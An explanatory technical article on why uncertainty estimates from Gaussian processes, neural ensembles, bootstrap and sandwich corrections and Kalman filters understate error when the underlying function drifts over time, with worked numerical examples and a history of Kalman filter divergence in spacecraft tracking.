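# Why uncertainty estimates that assume a fixed function miss the error caused by drift

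## What an uncertainty estimate measures and what it assumes about time

An uncertainty estimate is a number or range that a learning algorithm attaches to a prediction to indicate how far off it may be. A program that predicts a delivery van's travel time might answer 21 minutes, give or take 4. Decisions depend on both figures. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a physician who needs to know how likely a particular patient is to have sepsis. A model's average accuracy is little help with that. The paper also describes classifiers that withhold a prediction and issue a warning when their confidence falls below a threshold.

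Most formulas for uncertainty estimates assume that every data point, old or new, came from the same function. This is called the fixed-function or stationary-function assumption. When the function changes, the reported uncertainty can keep shrinking as data accumulate while the real error grows.

### Three parts of a prediction error

Here, a function is the rule that gives the average outcome for each input. For the van, the input is the route and the hour, and the function gives the average travel time. Individual trips vary around that average.

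Suppose the average was 20 minutes while the program collected its data, and the program's estimate came out at 21. Then the city closes a lane and the average rises to 26. Tomorrow's trip takes 28 minutes. The prediction misses by 7 minutes, which split exactly:

28 − 21 = (28 − 26) + (26 − 20) + (20 − 21) = 2 + 6 − 1

The 2 minutes are noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is random scatter in the observations that more data does not remove. The −1 minute is the error from limited data, which had made the estimate slightly too high. The 6 minutes are drift error, which arose because the function changed after the program gathered its data. More trips from before the closure would move the estimate towards 20 but would not reduce the drift error.

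*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) surveys programs that learn how their surroundings respond to their actions. It likewise treats randomness (stochasticity), uncertainty due to limited data, and change over time (non-stationarity) as separate problems with separate remedies. A model can also be wrong because it is too rigid to match even an unchanging function, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve.

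### Epistemic uncertainty, calibration and coverage

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from not knowing the function. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates it by comparing whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

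A single probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias could equally plausibly be anything. The probability of heads is one half in both cases, because the second coin's possible biases average to one half. To tell the cases apart, an algorithm has to track the spread of candidate functions as well as their average prediction, and most epistemic estimates measure that spread in some form.

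An estimate is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she announces a 70 per cent chance. Calibration alone does not make a forecast informative, because someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be calibrated too.

For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval. If a program issues 100 intervals for travel times and 90 contain the van's actual travel time, coverage is 90 per cent. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write the usual guarantee as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − δ, where X is the input, Y the outcome, C(X) the interval and δ the tolerated share of misses. This is marginal coverage, an average over all inputs. Conditional coverage is stricter and requires the same share at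 almost every input.

Averages over time can mislead in a similar way. Intervals that contain the true value 95 per cent of the time from January to November and 35 per cent of the time in December still average 90 per cent coverage over the year.

### What the data must have in common

Standard theory assumes that the training examples are independent and identically distributed, abbreviated i.i.d.: each pair of input and outcome is a separate draw from one and the same probability distribution. Drawing cards from a deck, and returning and shuffling each card before the next draw, satisfies the condition. Swapping the deck halfway through violates it. (A weaker condition, exchangeability, under which the order of the data carries no information, is enough for some prediction intervals, but it too rules out drift.)

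The fixed-function assumption is also weaker than i.i.d. because it allows the mix of inputs to change and allows a learner to choose its own inputs, as a robot does when it decides where to move. It requires only that the same input always lead to the same average outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate why this requirement matters with a coin of unknown bias. A series of tosses yields a confidence interval for the bias if the coin stays the same. But if someone might swap the coin between tosses, they write, assessing the uncertainty becomes "difficult, if not impossible".

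A joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is the product of two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), and either can change. Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs. Concept drift, in the narrower use of the term, is a change in p(y | x), the distribution of outcomes for a given input. Gruber and colleagues point out that usage varies, and some authors apply "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. The narrower use is more helpful here because only a change in p(y | x) violates the fixed-function assumption.

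Two examples from Gruber and colleagues show the difference. In the first, a photographer trains a classifier on pictures of animals in European cities and a few elephants and giraffes in a zoo, then uses it on pictures from a safari. Elephants are far more common in the safari pictures, but a picture of an elephant should still be labelled "elephant", so this is covariate shift. In the second, experts sort people's descriptions of their jobs into official categories. Experts from different institutes chose the same category for 57 per cent of the occupations, while two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71 or 84 per cent, depending on the institute. The same words lead to different labels at different institutes, so p(y | x) differs between them. If one institute revised its coding rules, p(y | x) would differ in the same way over time.

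Whether a change is concept drift or covariate shift can depend on which variables the learner records. If the van's program records only the route and the hour, the lane closure is concept drift. If it also records whether the lane is closed, the closure is an input value that was rare in its data, and the function of the enlarged input has not changed. In principle, recording every relevant variable would turn all concept drift into covariate shift. Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that this has little practical value, because people rarely know which variables are relevant or how to measure them.

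Drift may also be sudden or gradual. The lane closure is sudden, so all trips before it are out of date and all later ones are valid. Wear in a machine is gradual, so its records become less useful over time, with no single date when they all go out of date. Moerland and colleagues illustrate sudden drift with a small neural network fitted to 150 points from one function. They then changed the function, added 50 points from the new one and fitted the network to all 200 as if they all came from the same function. The resulting curve still followed the old points and matched the new function poorly.

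### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability model over functions that gives a predicted mean and standard deviation at every input. Researchers favour it for theoretical work because both quantities have exact formulas. Its main component is the kernel, k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. The commonly used squared-exponential kernel is largest when the two inputs are the same and falls towards zero as they move apart.

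Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, give the formulas in their standard form. With n observations, and an average of zero expected before any data arrive, they read:

μ(x) = cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

μ(x) is the predicted mean at a new input x, and s²(x) is the variance, whose square root s(x) is the standard deviation. The column y holds the n observed outcomes. The column c holds the kernel values between x and each observed input, and ᵀ turns it into a row. K is the n-by-n table of kernel values among the observed inputs. σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse, which for a single observation is ordinary division. The first term of the variance, k(x, x), is the uncertainty before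 any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it.

Take one observation, an outcome of 2 at the input x₁, with k(x, x) = 1 everywhere and σ² = 0.25. Then K + σ² = 1.25. The predictions at three places are:

| Place | Kernel value to x₁ | Mean μ | Variance s² | Standard deviation s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At x₁ itself | 1 | 1 ÷ 1.25 × 2 = 1.6 | 1 − 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Some way off | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 1.25 × 2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 | 0.89 |
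| Far away | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At x₁ the mean is 1.6 rather than the observed 2, because part of the observed value may be noise. Far from the data, the mean and variance return to their prior values. The standard deviation measures uncertainty about the function itself. The variance for the next noisy observation at x₁ also includes σ², which brings it to 0.45.

The variance thus depends on where the inputs lie. It rises for unfamiliar inputs, so it tends to reflect covariate shift. The outcomes y appear only in the formula for the mean, so as long as the kernel and noise level stay fixed, a conflict between old and new outcomes doesn't change the variance.

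When the function is fixed, s(x) works as intended. Moerland and colleagues plot a GP after 3 observations and after 10. After 3, the predictions are clearly wrong on one side of the plot, and the 95 per cent band widens there, though not by quite the right amount. After 10, the mean mostly follows the true function and the band is narrow. Iten and colleagues state the general guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies within β · s(x) of the mean at every input. The multiplier β depends on the noise, on δ and on how complicated the function may be. They add that the guarantee no longer applies in this form when the dynamics change, because the variance "reflects only statistical uncertainty under a stationary-function assumption".

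The word "stationary" has a second, unrelated use in this field. A stationary kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, as the squared-exponential kernel does. It describes a function that is equally smooth in every region of the input space, which doesn't mean the function will be the same next month. A GP for travel times by hour of the day assumes a fixed function whether or not its kernel is stationary. But if the calendar date is also an input, a stationary kernel can describe travel times that change from week to week.

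### Ensembles

Exact GP calculations require a lot of computation when datasets are large and inputs have many dimensions, so practitioners often use neural networks instead. They estimate uncertainty by training several networks and comparing their predictions. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) describes the usual construction, in which each network starts from different random parameters and trains on its own sample, drawn with replacement from a common dataset. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful but extrapolate differently where data are scarce. For classifiers, *JUCAL* (2026) gives the customary interpretation, in which the uncertainty of the individual networks represents aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement among them represents epistemic uncertainty.

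For predicted quantities, the total variance is the average of the members' variances (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their means (the epistemic part), by the law of total variance. Suppose three networks predict 20, 21 and 25 minutes for the van, each with a noise variance of 9. The aleatoric part is 9. The predictions average 22, so the epistemic part is (4 + 1 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 4.7, and the total is about 13.7. Some algorithms use a cruder measure, the largest difference between any two members' predictions, which here is 5 minutes.

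Disagreement among an ensemble's networks can understate epistemic uncertainty even without drift. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) used artificial data so that they could draw new datasets at will. They trained ten networks on each of 20 datasets and took the spread across all 200 networks as the reference. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks trained on one dataset captured only the variation due to random starting points, so it underestimated the full spread. Ensembles trained on resampled data also underestimated it.

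Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, reports a starker failure on a problem whose answer cannot be learned from the training data. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information), but the measured disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training because all eight converged on the same hedged prediction. By the same reasoning, networks trained on the same outdated dataset can converge on the same outdated answer, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is still correct.

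### Whether drift error counts as epistemic

The literature uses "epistemic uncertainty" in a broad and a narrow sense, and drift error falls under the first and outside the second.

In the broad sense, epistemic uncertainty is any uncertainty that further information could remove. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome at a given input, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. The van's 6 minutes of drift error are epistemic in this sense, because data from a few trips after the closure would reduce them. Jiménez and colleagues list five sources of epistemic uncertainty: the limits of the model class, the bias of the fitting procedure, the finite dataset, the randomness of training, and a shift between training and test data.

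In the narrow sense, epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty due to limited data, which is how Moerland and colleagues use the term. The review *Machine Learning (2025)* likewise describes it as usually meaning uncertainty about a model's parameters that a larger training set would reduce. According to Gruber and colleagues, the term used to be broader. Earlier authors also counted expert knowledge, additional variables and knowledge of the process behind the data as ways to reduce the uncertainty. With the rise of deep neural networks, many began to assume that the model was flexible enough to represent the truth and that only its parameters remained to be found, with more training data.

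The two senses coincide as long as there is only one kind of data to collect. Young gives a small example with two kinds. All training data come from one input, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the question concerns a second input, where the label equals a hidden bit. One observation at the second input would reveal the bit, but no number of observations at the first would reveal anything about it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect, so one cannot tell from a single epistemic number whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

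Drift fits this distinction, with dates in place of inputs, because trips from after the closure help and more trips from before it do not. The parallel is incomplete because the model in Young's construction includes the hidden bit, so an exact calculation gives the full uncertainty at the second input. A model that assumes a fixed function rules out change, so even an exact calculation leaves out drift.

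An uncertainty estimate can also count part of the drift as noise. If half the recorded trips average 20 minutes and half average 26, a program that fits one average to all of them gets 23. Each group's average is 3 minutes away from that, which adds 9 to the apparent variance of the noise. Jiménez and colleagues observed the same misattribution with a different cause. Where their networks had not yet learned the true curve, the systematic error raised the noise estimate while the epistemic estimate stayed low.

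The epistemic uncertainty that algorithms report usually covers only the part due to limited data, however their designers define the term. Iten and colleagues' error bound for changing systems has one term that is a multiple of s(x), which they call the standard epistemic uncertainty, and a separate term for the accumulated drift. Jiménez and colleagues advise users in safety-critical work to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. Under drift, the gap between the estimate and the true reducible uncertainty depends on how far the function has moved, and s(x) contains no information about that.

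## Estimating a quantity that moves

The effect of drift on an uncertainty estimate is easiest to calculate for a plain average. Suppose a sensor reads a quantity once per step. Each reading equals the true value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value rises by 0.01 per step, which would be hard to detect in a few dozen readings. A program that assumes the value is fixed predicts the next value by averaging the last n readings.

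Two errors affect this average. The noise variances of n readings add up to n, and dividing the sum of the readings by n divides its variance by n², which leaves 1/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical error due to noise. The drift error comes from the age of the readings. At the time of the next value, the newest reading is one step old and the oldest is n steps old, so their average age is (n + 1)/2 steps, and the value has risen by 0.01 in each step:

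standard error = 1/√n

drift error = 0.01 (n + 1)/2

The program reports only the standard error. Its nominal 95 per cent interval is the average plus or minus 1.96/√n, which would contain a fixed value in 95 per cent of cases. Because of the drift, the centre of the interval is too low by r standard errors on average, where r is the drift error divided by the standard error. The actual coverage is

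Φ(1.96 − r) − Φ(−1.96 − r)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The total error in the table is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

| Readings n | Standard error | Drift error | r | Total error | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.055 | 0.17 | 0.321 | 95% |
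| 27 | 0.192 | 0.140 | 0.73 | 0.238 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.505 | 5.05 | 0.515 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 50.005 | 5,000 | 50.005 | 0% |

As the number of readings increases from 10 to 10,000, the reported standard error falls by a factor of about 32, while the total error grows by a factor of about 156.

The total error is lowest at 27 readings. Its square is 1/n + 0.000025 (n + 1)², which is smallest where n² (n + 1) = 20,000. There the squared drift error is about half the squared standard error, so r is about 0.7. The proportion is the same for any slow, steady rise. If the value rose by only 0.001 per step, the best window would be about 126 readings, and the interval would again cover about 89 per cent of cases. An engineer who tunes the window for accuracy alone therefore gets intervals that are too narrow. She would have to widen the interval from ±0.377 to about ±0.458 to restore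 95 per cent coverage at 27 readings, and she would need to know the drift rate to calculate that.

Noise can hide the problem from anyone who checks the predictions. The intervals above are for the true value, but an observer usually sees only the next noisy reading. An interval for that reading must also allow for the reading's own noise, so at 100 readings it is about ±1.97 and covers 92 per cent of cases. The check looks nearly normal even though the interval for the true value almost always misses it.

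A steady rise is an unfavourable case because the drift error grows without limit. If the value instead swung between −1 and 1, the drift error of a long average would never exceed about 1. But the standard error would still fall towards zero, so the interval would miss the value at nearly every moment.

The same trade-off appears when a program estimates a probability distribution rather than one number. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) bounds the distance between the current distribution and the observed frequencies of the last r samples by the sum of a statistical error and a drift error. Increasing r reduces the statistical error but usually raises the drift error.

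### What the variance formula leaves out

The plain average is close to a special case of a Gaussian process (GP). When all n observations have the same input, the kernel value between any two of them is one number, v, and the variance formula from the previous section becomes

s² = vσ² / (nv + σ²)

If σ² is 1 and v is large, this is almost exactly 1/n. It doesn't depend on the outcomes or the dates. The general formula doesn't depend on the outcomes either, which *Regression*, a textbook chapter on Gaussian processes, attributes to a property of the Gaussian distribution.

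Suppose a GP with v = 1 and σ² = 0.25 is fitted to 100 observations at one input. In one record all the outcomes are 5. In another the first 50 are 2 and the last 50 are 8. For both records the GP gives a mean of 4.99 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the value has moved from 2 to 8, the mean is about 60 standard deviations too low. Reversing the order of the second record, so that the value appears to have fallen from 8 to 2, changes neither the mean nor the standard deviation.

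With fixed settings, an extra observation can lower the GP's variance but never raise it. An observation from ten years ago lowers it exactly as much as one from this morning at the same input. The GP therefore treats outdated observations as if they were current, which Iten and colleagues call the stale data problem. In *No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, Zhou and Shroff (2021) split the error of such a GP into a part from noise, a part from the pull towards the prior, and an additional part from the changing function.

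### Two worlds with the same record

No formula can infer the current drift from the record without an assumption about how the quantity can change.

A quantity could follow the same path up to the last reading and then do one of two things. In case A it rises by 0.01 as usual, and in case B it jumps to 10 above its value in case A. The readings have the same probability distribution in both cases, so a method that uses only the readings produces the same intervals with the same frequencies. If those intervals are shorter than 10, none of them can contain both new values. The coverage in the two cases therefore adds up to at most 100 per cent, so in at least one case it is 50 per cent or less. Intervals longer than 10 can contain both values, but the same argument applies to any interval shorter than 1,000 if the jump is 1,000.

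This argument does not apply if we assume the function is fixed. If the quantity cannot change, two worlds that differ today also differed in the past, and we can tell them apart with enough readings, so more data can justify a narrower interval.

Economists have studied the same problem for wrong models in general. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, consider a researcher who knows the exact distribution of the data, as if from an infinite sample, but whose model may be wrong. If nothing limits how wrong the model is, every value of the quantity of interest is compatible with every distribution of the data. The data can put a lower limit on the model's error, but not an upper limit. Likewise, a long record from the sensor can prove that the value has moved in the past, but it cannot put an upper limit on how far the value has moved since the last reading.

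*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) shows how a method can still use past data. Its setting is slightly more favourable, because the latest sample comes from the current distribution. But a single sample reveals little, so the drift error of any longer window remains unknown, and the algorithm does not estimate it. It starts with a window of r = 1 sample, compares the last r samples with the last 2r, and doubles the window as long as the difference is small.

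A similar rule works fairly well for the sensor. The average of the last n readings and the average of the last 2n differ by 0.005n because of drift, and by about 1/√(2n) because of noise. If the program stops doubling the window when the difference exceeds two standard deviations of the noise, it will most often settle on 64 readings, because the difference between the averages of 64 and 128 readings usually exceeds that threshold. The drift error at 64 readings is 0.325, far below the 50 of the full record, but it is 2.6 times the standard error. The rule therefore finds a reasonable window, but 1.96/√n is still too small a margin of error.

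### Estimating the noise from the data

One objection is that the program assumed the noise was 1. In practice, it would estimate the noise from the residuals, which are the differences between the readings and their average, and drift makes the residuals larger.

For a steady rise of 0.01 per step, the spread of the true values within the window adds 0.0001 (n² − 1)/12 to the variance of the residuals. At 27 readings this is 0.006, which is too little to matter. At 100 it is 0.083, which raises the standard error from 0.100 to 0.104 and coverage from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent. At 10,000 it is about 833, which raises the estimated standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 28.9 and makes the standard error 28.9 ÷ 100, or 0.289. The drift error of 50.005 is still about 173 standard errors.

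The correction fails because the program divides the estimated noise by √n. This is right for independent errors, which largely cancel when averaged, but errors due to drift don't cancel because every past value lies below the next one. For long windows, the drift error is roughly √(3n) times the re-estimated standard error, so it still grows relative to the stated uncertainty as data accumulate.

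The residuals contain evidence of the drift. They rise from about −50 at the start of the record to about +50 at the end. A program that computes only their overall size discards this pattern, and would get the same result if someone shuffled the readings.

Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, build a similar correction into the probability model. They describe it as a "somewhat disappointing feature" of the GP that its predictive covariance ignores the outcomes once the kernel is set. Their Student-t process uses the GP's formula but multiplies the covariance by

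(ν + β − 2) / (ν + n − 2)

Here β measures how far the n outcomes lie from the model's predictions, and ν controls how strongly such deviations affect the result. If the model is right, β averages about n and the factor is close to 1. If the outcomes are more scattered than predicted, the factor exceeds 1 and the stated uncertainty grows.

Shah and colleagues found the Student-t process more robust than the GP to sudden changes and wrong models. But the outcomes affect its covariance only through this one factor, which scales the covariance equally at every input. If only a robot's left motor weakens, the factor raises the uncertainty about both motors. With the sensor's 10,000 readings and a moderate ν, the factor is about 834, so the standard error is again 0.289.

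### Fitting the settings of a Gaussian process

A GP's variance is independent of the outcomes only if the kernel and the noise level are fixed. Practitioners usually choose these settings, called hyperparameters, to fit the data. *Functional Gaussian processes for regression with linear PDE models* (2014) notes that the predictive covariance then depends implicitly on the outcomes. Drift can therefore affect the stated uncertainty, but if the GP's inputs don't include a date, the model can represent drift only as noise or as roughness of the function.

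The textbook chapter *Regression* demonstrates these two interpretations on data without drift. The most important setting is the length-scale, which is roughly the distance between inputs over which the function can change noticeably. The chapter generates data from a GP with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. It then imposes a wrong length-scale and lets the fitting procedure choose the other settings:

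| Length-scale | Fitted noise | How the model explains the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (too short) | 0.00005 | A rapidly varying function with almost no noise |
| 3 (too long) | 0.89 | A slowly varying function with a lot of noise |

Two neighbouring points in these data have different outcomes. With the correct settings, most of the difference is fitted as noise, but the short length-scale makes the function change sharply between the points.

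When drift makes old and new outcomes conflict, a model that assumes a fixed function can fit the conflict only as noise or as variation across inputs. If the inputs are identical, the function can take only one value there, so the conflict has to be fitted as noise. A larger noise estimate widens the interval, but s(x) still shrinks as more observations arrive at that input. If the inputs differ slightly, the model can instead fit a shorter length-scale, which lets the function change quickly between old and new points. The stated uncertainty then grows mainly in the gaps between observations, which need not be where the function has changed.

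The usual fitting criterion is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes under a given choice of settings. In the textbook's example, it clearly favours the correct settings. But it can only rank the candidates included in the comparison, so if they all assume a fixed function, the highest-ranked one does too.

### Bootstrap and sandwich corrections

The bootstrap and the sandwich estimator are two common ways to compute standard errors that remain useful when a model is wrong. Both estimate how much a fitted value would vary from sample to sample, without relying on the model's assumptions about the noise.

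To bootstrap the sensor's average, a program draws 10,000 readings with replacement from the original 10,000, averages them, and repeats this many times. The averages have a standard deviation of about 28.9 ÷ √10,000, or 0.289. The sandwich formula is so named because it places the measured variability of the data between two copies of a term for how sharply the model's fit worsens away from its best value. For an average with an assumed noise of 1, the outer terms equal 1 and the middle term is the variance of the residuals, 834. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.289 again.

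So both methods reproduce the standard error computed from the residuals, and the next value is still 173 standard errors away. Each resample mixes old and new readings in roughly the original proportions, so its average, like the original average, lies near the middle of the record. For the same reason, an ensemble's networks can agree on an outdated answer even when each trains on its own resampled data.

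Buja classes both methods as model-robust standard errors and notes that in theory they can be larger or smaller than the model's own standard errors by any factor. A diagnostic test can detect large differences. For the sensor, the model-robust standard error is 29 times the model's own, a clear sign that something is wrong with the model. But either drift or more noise than the model assumed could produce this ratio, and the two need different fixes.

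Bayesian theory explains what these corrections do repair. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over a parameter's possible values and uses data to update it to a posterior distribution. A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. If the model is correct and sufficiently regular, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that with enough data the posterior is approximately normal and a 95 per cent credible interval also has about 95 per cent coverage.

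Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove a version of the theorem for wrong models. The posterior still approaches a narrowing normal distribution, but it concentrates on the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the true distribution of the data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Economists call this parameter value the pseudo-true value.

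The width of the posterior may also be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart's example corresponds to averaging the sensor's readings when there is no drift. The model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1, but the true value is σ, so the 95 per cent credible interval is ±1.96/√n when it should be ±1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the interval contains the true mean only about 67 per cent of the time. If σ is 0.5, it almost always does. The sandwich formula corrects this width. *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (Müller, 2013) shows that replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich variance generally improves inference about the pseudo-true value in large samples.

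In the sensor's case, however, the error is mainly in where the interval is centred. If the quantity started at zero, the best-fitting constant is its average over the 10,000 readings, 50.005, but the next value is 100.01. With a very broad prior, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the average of the readings, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sandwich formula increases the standard deviation to 0.289 but does not move the centre. As the record grows, the best-fitting constant rises only half as fast as the quantity.

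Kleijn and van der Vaart work out their result in detail for independent draws from a single distribution, but the distribution of drifting data changes over time. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give a preliminary extension to independent data whose distribution differs from one observation to the next. The sensor example does not need a general theorem, because one can calculate the posterior directly.

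A more flexible model would not help if it were flexible only in how it used the inputs. According to *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, the posterior of a model with infinitely many parameters likewise settles near the closest distribution that its prior allows. A GP or a large neural network may be able to represent almost any function of route and hour, but without the date as an input it still has to fit one function to the whole record.

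Work on misspecified models states this restriction openly, but its terms can mislead. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls a credible set "well-calibrated" if it contains the best-fitting value with the stated probability. By that definition, an interval around 50 can be well calibrated while the quantity is at 100. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009) objects that the sandwich method ignores bias. It argues that the ordinary standard errors are nearly right when the model is nearly right, and that when the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance of parameters that are meaningless except perhaps as descriptive statistics. The sensor's long-run average fits that description, since it summarizes the past fairly but is a poor estimate of the present value.

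Andrews and colleagues construct intervals for the true value rather than the pseudo-true one, with no limit on how wrong the model may be. The intervals are centred on the pseudo-true value and widen as the data conflict more with the model. Their coverage is correct on average over a class of prior beliefs in which the model's error is equally likely to point in any direction. Under such beliefs, the size of the error visible as conflict within the data indicates how large the hidden part may be. Steady drift does not fit this premise because every past value of the quantity the sensor measures lies on the same side of the next one, so the hidden part of the error is much larger than the visible conflict would suggest.

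### Models that include time

A probability model can avoid the failures above by including time, which those estimates leave out.

Suppose the program fits a straight line to the sensor's readings against the step number and extends the line by one step. The standard error of this prediction is about 2/√n, or 0.02 at 10,000 readings, which is twice that of the plain average because the program must also estimate the slope. But the prediction has no drift error, and its nominal 95 per cent interval covers 95 per cent of cases. Old readings are useful again because they help determine the slope.

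Fitting a line means assuming a fixed rate of change instead of a fixed value. If the rise had stopped 100 steps before the end of the record, the line would still predict about 99.99 for a quantity that had levelled off at 99. The prediction would be off by about 50 standard errors, and the standard error formula would not reflect this, for the same reason as before.

Other models assume less about the direction of change. A Kalman filter adds a little variance at every step, called process noise, to account for unpredictable movement. A GP can use a kernel that includes time, so that old observations count for less. The variance formula then contains the dates, and the stated uncertainty grows as the data age. How fast it grows depends on the assumed rate of change, which the designer must set in advance or estimate from past changes. The record alone cannot guarantee that the next change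 will resemble past ones, for the reason given in the two-worlds argument.

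## Tracking spacecraft with a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, updates an estimate and its stated uncertainty each time a new measurement arrives. McGee and Schmidt (1985), in *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace*, trace its first publicly known application to NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s. Researchers there were working on navigation around the Moon. Smith, Schmidt and McGee (1962), in *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position*, used the filter to estimate a spacecraft's position and velocity on board.

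The fixed-function assumption seems ideal for a coasting spacecraft, because the craft's starting position and velocity, together with the law of gravity, determine its whole path. Even an old measurement therefore helps to locate it now. Sherman (1965), in *Study to Investigate the Stability in Orbit Determination*, formulated the usual problem this way, with the term for random disturbances set to zero. He wrote that he knew of no general proof that the filter was stable in this use.

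Real spacecraft depart from the model because engines push slightly harder or softer than planned and gravity is uneven. These departures caused filter divergence, in which the filter's computed error shrinks while the true error grows. Jazwinski (1969), in *Adaptive filtering*, proposed a way to prevent the divergence that engineers had seen in orbit determination. Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, called divergence perhaps the Kalman filter's greatest drawback.

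### Predict, compare, correct

For a single quantity, the filter stores an estimate m and its stated variance P. The designer supplies R, the variance of the noise in each reading, and q, the process noise, which is the variance allowed for unpredictable change between readings. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Predict: the estimate stays at m, because the change is as likely to be up as down, and its variance rises to P⁻ = P + q.
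2. Compare: a reading y arrives, and the filter computes the prediction error y − m. If the settings are right, this error has variance P⁻ + R.
3. Correct: the estimate moves to m + K(y − m), where K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), and the variance falls to (1 − K)P⁻.

The weight K is the Kalman gain. Suppose m = 10, P = 0.2, q = 0.05 and R = 0.75. The predicted variance is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the gain is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. A reading of 12 moves the estimate a quarter of the way, to 10.5, and the variance falls to 0.1875.

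For a spacecraft, m becomes a list of position and velocity components. The predict step uses the equations of motion to advance m in time. K becomes a matrix that converts the difference between a measurement, such as a radio measurement, and its predicted value into a correction to every component of m.

As with the Gaussian process, the variance does not depend on the readings, so in a linear model with fixed settings an engineer can calculate P before launch for every future step.

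### How the filter diverges

Hagar shows that if q is zero, the gain after k readings is 1 / (k + R/P₀), where P₀ is the initial variance. When the initial estimate is very uncertain, the gain is almost exactly 1/k, and the filter computes the plain average of all the readings. The tenth reading gets a weight of 0.1 when it arrives, and the ten-thousandth gets 0.0001.

Suppose the quantity follows a random walk and the reading noise has variance 1. Before each reading, the quantity takes a random step with mean 0 and variance 0.0001, so a typical step is 0.01. These steps go both ways and partly cancel, unlike the steady rise in the moving-average example.

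A filter with q = 0 states a variance of 1/n after n readings. Its actual error also includes the steps. Readings from before a step contain none of it, so the average misses a share (j − 1)/n of the step that precedes reading j. Squaring these shares, adding them up and multiplying by 0.0001 gives about 0.0001 n/3, and the total is

actual variance ≈ 1/n + 0.0001 n/3

The last column of the table is for a filter with the correct process noise, q = 0.0001, whose stated and actual errors agree.

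| Readings n | Gain with q = 0 | Stated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation | Both, with q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.114 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.185 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.577 | 0.100 |

The actual error of the filter with q = 0 falls to 0.107 after about 173 readings and then rises. After 10,000 readings it is about 58 times the stated error, and a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value 2.7 per cent of the time.

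By then a new reading hardly moves the estimate. If the quantity jumps by 5, the next reading shifts the estimate by about 0.0005 on average. After 100 more readings the estimate has moved 0.05 toward the new value, and it needs 10,000 to cover half the jump.

Engineers call the divergence true when the error grows without limit, as it does here, and apparent when the error stays bounded but is much larger than the filter's estimate of it. Rounding can cause similar problems even when the model is right. Apollo's flight computer used 16-bit arithmetic, and subtracting nearly equal variances loses accuracy. This led the engineer Potter to develop a square-root form of the filter, although his version could not include process noise.

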